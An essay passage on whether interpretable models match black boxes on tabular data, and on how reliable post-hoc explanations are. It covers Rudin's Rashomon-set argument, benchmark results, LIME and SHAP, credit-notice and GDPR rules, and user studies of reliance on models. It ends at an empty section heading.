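Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complicated model in F has a simple neighbour whose predictions differ from its own by at most 0.004 on average, and suppose the loss never changes by more than the predictions do. If the best model has a loss of 0.195 and θ is 0.01, the set contains the models in F with a loss of at most 0.205. A complicated model with a loss of 0.200 then has a simple neighbour with a loss of at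 most 0.204, which is also in the set. A larger set can hold more complicated models that are far enough apart to have different simple neighbours, so it contains several different simple models.

This deduction is proved, but whether its premises hold for a particular table of loans or patients is an empirical question. One premise is that simple models can come close enough to complicated ones, which fails if the outcome depends on an interaction that the simple models cannot represent. The other is that the set contains many different functions. A large set may not meet this condition, because swapping two units in a neural network changes its list of weights but not its predictions, so the set can contain millions of versions of one unreadable function.

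Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, based on the fact that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same tabular dataset. This evidence is indirect, since the algorithms could have found nearly the same function. For some datasets, her group can now list every good sparse decision tree. The list shows how many trees are nearly as good as the best tree, but not whether the best tree is as good as a boosted model.

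The modeller's choice among equally accurate models matters to the people being judged. Two models that are each right 65% of the time could, in the extreme case, disagree about 70% of defendants. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model they find easiest to read, or add constraints, without losing accuracy. But if one model rates a defendant as dangerous and an equally accurate one rates the same defendant as safe, the defendant could fairly object that the choice of model was arbitrary.

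### What noise does

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues connect large Rashomon sets with outcomes that the features only partly determine. Suppose two models misclassify 10% and 14% of cases, and then a quarter of the outcomes, chosen at random, are reversed. The error rates become 30% and 32%, so the gap shrinks from four percentage points to two. With θ = 0.02, the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

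Noise also makes models harder to compare. On 2,000 test loans, the standard error of an error rate rises from about 0.7 percentage points when the rate is 10% to about 1.0 when it is 30%. Flexible models that have memorised chance patterns in the training data do worse on the test, so the modeller switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. The effect of random reversals on the gap can be calculated, but it takes evidence to show that modellers respond by simplifying and that loan or arrest records contain this kind of noise.

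Rudin limits her denial of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to tabular problems with noisy outcomes, such as predicting who will default on a loan. She agrees that large neural networks, which dominate vision and language, made a huge difference there. In most problems in those fields, the label is not random once the input is known, just as a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair.

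Breiman's own results fit this division fairly well. When he replaced single trees with random forests, the error rate fell by about one percentage point on a set of diabetes records, but by about nine on a set of printed letters.

### Manholes in New York

Rudin's project on New York City's electrical grid began in 2007. Her team had to predict fires and explosions in the city's manholes from records that included dispatchers' trouble tickets and the results of a new inspection programme. Boosting and support vector machines, both leading methods at the time, did no better than logistic regression, and correcting the data raised accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

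The power company's engineers could read the logistic regressions, and their comments led the team to repair the data and restate the problem. Rudin concludes that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out much of the value of readable models, because in practice people look at a model, correct the data and build another.

This is one project, described by the person who led it, and no second team tried a black box on the same records with the same engineers. Tests and post-hoc explanations might have exposed some of the same faults. Still, the gain in accuracy was real, and a benchmark with a fixed dataset cannot measure it.

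### What the benchmarks show

The best evidence for Breiman's side comes from large comparisons by people who were not trying to defend readable models. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 they considered realistic and sound. They tried up to 200 settings for most models, often in consultation with the models' developers, and tested ensembles that combine several versions of one model. The computing would have taken about 15 years on a single machine.

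They ranked the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. The last column below shows how much lower the best model's error was on average, as a percentage.

| Tuned and ensembled model | Elo | Gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
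| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM should therefore beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of datasets. *Tabular Machine Learning*, from Codesota, has a more recent copy of the ranking, in which the difference is about 160 points, so LightGBM should win on a little over 70% of datasets. Nearly all of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning, since the two models had almost identical ratings with default settings, 1206 and 1202. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, ranked above random forests, which Breiman offered as the accurate alternative to readable models.

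Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The AUCs for single datasets are more informative:

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, FICO home-equity data | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default, "Give Me Some Credit" data | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default, credit-card clients | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk, 1,000 German applicants | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
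| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.844 |
| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.776 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

The first two columns are for single tuned models, while the best model was sometimes an ensemble.

Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found several that were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, the lending industry's standard. Logistic regression is also less accurate in the first three rows of the table, but the explainable boosting machine closes about nine-tenths of the gap there. A lender can therefore get most of the improvement without a black box by replacing straight lines with curves. On the German data the explainable boosting machine closes hardly any of the gap, but the scores there vary by about 0.02 from one test split to another, which is more than the gap.

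The last two rows are a problem for Rudin's argument. Both outcomes are hard to predict, with the best models reaching AUCs of only 0.776 and 0.852, yet the readable model trails by more than 0.04 on each. Noise evidently does not guarantee that curves and pairs will do as well as anything else. The coupon data come from a paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote. Someone might still find a different readable model that does better on these two tables.

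The readable model does even worse on outcomes with little random variation, as expected from Rudin's argument. Its typical error was about 20% larger than the best model's for diamond prices, and about 80% larger for the sound a wing section makes in a wind tunnel.

Erickson and colleagues also excluded data with distribution shift from TabArena and did no feature engineering, so its ranking doesn't show which model would perform best in another country or after a team had spent months improving the data.

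### Models trained on artificial tables

The most accurate tabular models of 2026 are mostly foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once, often on artificial tables. A bank, for example, can give the network its past loan records and a new applicant's details, and the network returns a prediction without further training. The prediction depends on both the artificial tables that shaped the network's weights and the bank's records, which the network uses afresh each time.

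Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-TabLDM*, describe a model with about 70 million weights, trained entirely on artificial data. It ranked fourth across TabArena's 51 datasets, almost level with a system that spends four hours building an ensemble for each dataset. On the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number, the best model's error was on average 1.7% lower than this model's and 8.4% lower than that of tuned and ensembled LightGBM.

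Foundation models also did well in other comparisons. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest ones had a win rate of about 83% on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* tested 13 models on 19 datasets. The foundation model LimiX-2 had an Elo of 1503, against 673 for LightGBM, 554 for logistic regression and 527 for XGBoost. The test did not include an explainable boosting machine. In some studies, the mean scores of foundation models are two to four points above those of boosted trees, a larger gap than those Rudin dismissed as negligible.

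So the claim that black boxes have no advantage on tabular data was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. It is also hard to predict when they will have an advantage. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of TabArena's datasets that would predict when foundation models beat other models. Only one of the hundreds of candidates was robustly associated with the size of the gap, and even that one did not help predict the winner on a dataset left out of the analysis. With only 51 datasets, they could have missed a real pattern, but for now a bank has to try both kinds of model on its own data.

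Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. KernelICL (2026) changes the last stage of the network so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and the weights add up to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two defaulted, the predicted risk is 80%. KernelICL's developers report that it performs about as well as other tabular foundation models.

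A loan officer could look up those three borrowers and check whether their records are correct, which is impossible with an ordinary foundation model. An unreadable network still sets the weights, though, so the officer would see which borrowers counted as similar but not why. If the network spreads the weight over thousands of borrowers, the list is also too long to be useful.

### When do one or two points matter?

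One more percentage point of accuracy gives 10,000 more correct predictions in a million, and five more in 500. A payment company that screens millions of transactions for fraud benefits greatly from that improvement, and it soon learns from customers' complaints whether the improvement is real. A county court handles far fewer cases and gets no such feedback about the people it detains.

When a test includes few cases, a one-point lead in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose two models disagree about 200 of 2,000 test loans, and the black box is right about 110 of those and the readable model about the other 90. That gives the black box a one-point lead, but if the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. If the same proportions appeared in 20,000 loans, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

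A model's lead on the original data can also be small compared with the accuracy it loses in a new setting. The AUC of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network fell by more than 0.1 in a new hospital system. A hospital that chose a black box for an extra 0.01 of AUC would be less likely to notice the fault behind such a drop, and could easily lose more than it gained.

A gain in average accuracy may not benefit everyone. Fuster and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that random forests predicted defaults on American mortgages better than logistic regression did, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change.

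Rudin proposes a rule for high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. The rule is difficult to apply because regulators must decide what counts as equal. For credit-card defaults, a regulator who tolerates a gap of 0.005 in AUC would reject the black box, while one who tolerates only 0.002 would allow it. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. That seems easier to justify, because nobody can yet predict the size of the gap from a dataset's general properties. It would also give companies a reason to look for a good readable model, although a company that wanted to sell its black box would have little reason to look hard.

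## Can an explanation added afterwards justify trust?

A company that prefers to keep its black-box model can still use a separate method to explain each prediction. Many of these methods vary the inputs, record how the predictions change and summarise the results, without using the model's internal workings. How far anyone should trust the summary depends on what the method calculates, which differs among the four best-known kinds of explanation.

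### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates a black box with a simple formula that only has to be right near one case. To explain an applicant's score, it creates many artificial applicants by randomly changing the real one's features, and runs them all through the black box. It then finds the weighted sum g that minimises

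Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + (a penalty for the complexity of g).

Here f(z) is the black box's prediction for the artificial applicant z, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as z becomes less like the real applicant. The weights in g are the explanation.

Those weights depend on how widely the artificial applicants are spread. For example, the fraud score from the two-unit network measures the gap between an applicant's stated income and the income on the tax return. One applicant states 3, but the return shows 2. If the artificial applicants state 2, 3 and 4, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the best straight line rises by 1 per unit of stated income. If they state 0, 3 and 6, their scores are 2, 1 and 4, and with equal weighting the best line rises by only 1/3 per unit. Both lines are correct, but the narrow one describes a small change, while the wide one averages over a range in which the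 score first falls and then rises. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that local explanations are sensitive to this choice of spread, according to *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026).

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies the same rule to the features behind a prediction. Feature i receives

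φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature makes when the features arrive one at a time in random order.

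Suppose a model has two features, A and B:

| What is known about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

A adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.50.

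On their own, though, A adds only 0.20 and B only 0.10. The other 0.20 is an interaction, which appears only when the applicant has both. The formula gives half of it to each feature, and nobody can recover it from the final figures. A model in which A always adds 0.30 and B always adds 0.20 would get the same explanation. But removing A would lower the applicant's risk to 0.20 in the first model and to 0.30 in the second, so a lender that refuses anyone above 0.25 would approve the loan only under the first.

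"Known" also needs a definition, because most models cannot run with features missing. SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other people's records and averages the predictions. When features are correlated, this can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account, and the model's predictions for them affect the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the result as "technically correct but causally misleading".

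### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels of a picture matter to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. Pixels with larger effects appear brighter.

Such maps are often speckled, so researchers have developed variants. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several. In its version of SmoothGrad, a computer adds random noise to 64 copies of the picture and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank picture, gradually changes it into the real one and averages the gradients along the way. This helps when a feature contributes to the score but a tiny change in it has no effect. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so x seems irrelevant. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third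 of the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives 1, the full amount x has added to the score.

A saliency map does not show what the network does with the pixels. Rudin presents two maps for the same photograph of a dog, and the map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

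### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the bank with the logistic regression refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 40%. The applicant with two late payments and debts of half a year's income had a predicted risk of 45%. Debts of 39% of a year's income would have brought the risk just under 40%, and one fewer late payment would have brought it down to 25%. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares a late payment with an amount of debt. The applicant can act only on the first, by paying off debt, because a late payment cannot be undone.

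Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed case. Rudin still considers counterfactuals insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 might be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the model has no information about that. A counterfactual also identifies one change that would reverse the decision but doesn't describe the rest of the formula.

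### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%. Rudin argues that as long as nobody knows which applicants those are, people cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them.

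This argument is convincing for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but a statement about one case can be true without replacing the model. For example, having more than three prior crimes is enough to determine the arrest tree's prediction, and a person can be told this without seeing the whole tree. A counterfactual that passes its check is also exactly right. Someone who can query the black box can check whether the imitation gives the same result for a particular applicant.

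Agreement is not enough, however, because two formulas can reach the same answer from different features. Rudin's example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a regression that predicted COMPAS scores in Broward County from race, age, criminal record and a few other facts, and found that race still made a difference after they adjusted for the rest. Rudin treats the regression as an explanation of COMPAS and says ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that the scores depend on race.

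To see how this mistake can arise, suppose a score gives 10 points to anyone under 21 and none to anyone else, so it depends only on age. An analyst records only whether people are under 25. If 60% of the Black defendants under 25 are also under 21, compared with 40% of the white defendants, their average scores are 6 and 4, and the analyst's regression shows a two-point effect of race. ProPublica sorted ages into three broad bands, and COMPAS seems to depend on age nonlinearly, so some of the race effect ProPublica found could have come from age.

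ProPublica's position is that it was measuring a difference in scores, not reconstructing the formula. Its article pointed out that race is not one of the 137 questions. Its best-known finding does not depend on imitating COMPAS either. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both statements can be true if the overall rearrest rate differs between the groups. Rudin is right to object to reading the regression as a description of how COMPAS works, but her objection does not apply to the gap in error rates.

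### Does the map depend on the model?

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change. In another test, they compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

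Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp pictures, hardly did. The Guided Backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. People judging these maps by eye could easily have approved of them, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird". The test can expose a bad method, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

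### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

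The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, they took the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches when both worked with patches of the image. But the rankings from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, two gradient methods that worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

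On the COMPAS data, the methods often gave similar lists of the five most important features, but this overlap overstates their agreement. The data have only seven features, so two lists of five drawn at random would share 71% of their entries on average.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving from a baseline to the input, and a feature can matter a lot for one and little for the other. But people rarely choose between methods on those grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When one of the pair came from SHAP, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time, often because of its theory or its popularity. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts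 in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### An impossibility theorem

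An applicant whose income has a positive Shapley value may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the Shapley value may be no help at all in answering this.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model has no interactions between features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own part of the model alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people have often counted as advantages.

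With only one feature, completeness is enough to cause the problem. If the applicant's predicted risk is 0.30 and the average is 0.20, the attribution has to be 0.10, whether the risk is rising or falling at the applicant's income, because the slope does not enter the calculation. The proof for many features is similar. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, one can build a model that has both by changing the model only in places far from the applicant. A model whose predicted risk rises near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution as one whose predicted risk falls there, and people cannot use the attribution to distinguish the two, whatever rule they apply.

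Stated as a test, the result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule correctly identifies each rising model at least 80% of the time, it correctly identifies at least one falling model no more than 20% of the time. Guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time does equally well.

The theorem assumes a flexible class of models, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but excludes linear models, for which the methods work. It also concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might never produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases. They raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. They then checked whether the explanations would have predicted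 that direction.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the question was about small changes, which these methods measure. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The remedy is to query the model directly. In one example, the researchers want to know whether ten pixels containing a watermark affect a prediction. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A computer can often run these queries quickly, but someone has to know what to test for, and many people turn to an explanation because they don't know.

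### Tests with a known answer

An explanation is easiest to check when the right answer is known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to detect past heart attacks. Because that model is readable, they could calculate each feature's overall importance exactly. They then applied LIME and SHAP to the model as if it were a black box.

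SHAP ranked about 86% of feature pairs correctly with 25 samples and about 93% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% regardless of the number of samples, and roughly six of its top ten features were among the true top ten. SHAP therefore recovered the overall ranking fairly well, but this was an easy case because the model has no interactions among three or more features. An accurate overall ranking also does not guarantee an accurate explanation for one patient.

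Results also vary with the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time on Californian house prices. On wine quality, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Rudin's illustrative figure of one wrong explanation in ten falls within this range.

SHAP did worse on features inside a neural network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports adjusting 116 internal features and recording the effects. SHAP's ranking correlated at only about 0.28 with the size of the effects and had no reliable relation to their direction.

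Even an accurate explanation describes only the model that the company happened to choose. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models to explain the actions of cars in traffic scenes. All 100 performed within 2% of one another, yet SHAP ranked their features in significantly different ways. Each ranking might be right about its own model. But it would be a mistake for a driver or a refused borrower to take such a reason as a fact about the world, because they would have received a different one if training had started from another random number.

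### Choosing a measure of fidelity

These questions would be easier to settle if people agreed on how to measure fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that respectable measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, tests whether the prediction holds when only the features an explanation names are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the prediction changes greatly when those features are removed.

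Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a past bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy gets a perfect score on the first measure, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, but it fails completely on the second, because the lender would still refuse the applicant for the default. If the lender refused only people with both problems, the results would be reversed.

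Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies the claim the explanation is supposed to convey. This seems right, and it affects Rudin's argument too, since "90% correct" has no definite meaning without a measure. A company that can choose both the method and the measure can abuse this freedom by trying combinations until one makes its model look good.

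A dishonest company can also build a model that fools explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP. These tools query a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect such cases and apply a harmless formula to them, while it continues to discriminate against real applicants. The explanation then accurately describes the harmless formula, but not how the model treats real applicants. An auditor who has only these tools may catch a biased model but cannot certify that a model is fair.

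### Hints for developers

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that developers use them to find real faults in models. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

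Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody planted. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, saliency maps highlighted the left-right markers before the researchers swapped them. Even Rudin accepts that an explanation would have exposed a similar fault in the pneumonia networks, which had picked up the word "portable" on some images.

In these cases people treated the explanation as a hint and then looked for better evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes the same view, describing explanations as signals to use "alongside other debugging, validation, and verification approaches". A developer who follows a false hint loses an afternoon, but a misleading explanation does more damage to a refused applicant, who usually cannot run an experiment to check it.

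Developers can also miss faults this way. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks to rely on misleading signals and tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not already know what to look for. The methods they tested were mostly ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see in a picture, such as a slight blur. Explanations that look normal are therefore poor evidence that a model has no such fault. Experiments have given mixed results on whether explanations help the people who use a model's predictions.

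### What American lenders must tell applicants

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the "principal reasons". Lenders normally list no more than four. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may use any model and does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

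Shanklin and colleagues trace the recent changes. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for these rules, stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal for harming one group more than another, regardless of the lender's intent. The duty to give accurate reasons remained in force throughout.

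Accuracy is hard to define here for the reason that the example with A and B showed. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, and the bank applied for a patent. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference customer and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors, measured on the same scale as the bank's z:

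| Factor | Effect on z | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 4, only together with high card use | 2 |
| High card use | 4, only together with a short history | 2 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting the card use alone would lower z by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card-use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

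Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help does not always work. If either of two problems triggers the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The choice of reference customer also matters. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a customer who was better than three-quarters of people on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone who only just qualified, since the applicant wants to know what they lacked for approval.

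### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its non-binding preamble.

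The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

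The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and being introduced in stages, adds a right for people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A bank could use a black box and still comply by giving a good description of how it used the system.

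France comes closer to requiring a readable model, though only for public bodies. Since 2016, people there have been able to ask for the parameters behind an algorithmic decision about them and, where appropriate, the weights applied to their case. An agency using a large neural network would struggle to give a useful answer.

### Regulating the model instead

All these laws leave the choice of model to the organisation and regulate what it tells people afterwards. Rudin proposes regulating the choice itself by banning black boxes that a readable model can match. A company that sold a black box would have to make sure no equally good readable model existed, and Rudin suggests treating a failure to do so as a form of false advertising. Since a published formula earns no licence fees, she proposes paying its developers a lump sum. She accepts that an overly broad rule could drive companies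 out of fields where their models would do some good.

For credit, the proposal has a clear advantage over a duty to explain. To check a lender's reasons against a black box, an official must first choose a method and a measure of fidelity, and the lender can dispute both. With a readable model, the official can compare the reasons with the formula. But the proposal would still allow a black box that predicts better, and the people it affects would still depend on explanations added afterwards.

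Even if the model were readable and contained the interaction between card use and credit history, the lender would still have to decide whether to name one factor, both or neither in the notice. Under the 2025 judgment, sending a European applicant the formula might not be enough, even if an expert could read it easily.

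## Do people judge a model better when they can see how it works?

Sending an applicant the formula, or a doctor a heatmap with a diagnosis, helps only if it lets them judge the decision or diagnosis better. Researchers have tested whether it does by showing people the same predictions with and without a view of how the model produced them.

Their results make sense only if we distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude to a model, while trustworthiness depends on how well the model does its job. A loan officer may trust a bad model because it comes from a famous company, or distrust a good one after seeing one mistake. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also separates trust from reliance, which is how much a model influences what a person does. An officer who distrusts a model may still follow it because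 the bank expects that. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, a common measure is

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's and u₂ is the person's final one. Suppose a clinician looks at an ultrasound scan and estimates that a pregnancy has lasted 180 days. The model's estimate is 200, and the clinician settles on 190. The weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5.

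This number doesn't show whether the clinician was right to move. Nicolson and colleagues call relying on the model appropriate if its estimate was better than the clinician's own, and over-reliance if it was worse. They call ignoring a better estimate under-reliance. If the true figure is 198 days, the clinician relied on the model appropriately, and if it is 182, the clinician over-relied. This rule can produce odd results. If the true figure is 188, the model was off by 12 days and the clinician by only 8, so the move counts as over-reliance, even though the final estimate is off by only 2. The accuracy of the final decisions therefore also matters.

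### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 online workers to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before each. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. One model used only two of the facts, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other used all eight. Some people could see their model's weights and others could not.

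In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, and people who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. But on the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. The model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions, so following it would have helped them. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

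The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. In the fourth, some people saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people moved further from the model's price, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant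 difference. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again did worse.

Distraction is a plausible explanation, although a formula that includes bathrooms and floor area may also simply look sensible. Either way, the remedy is easy to apply. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

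### Clinicians and biased models

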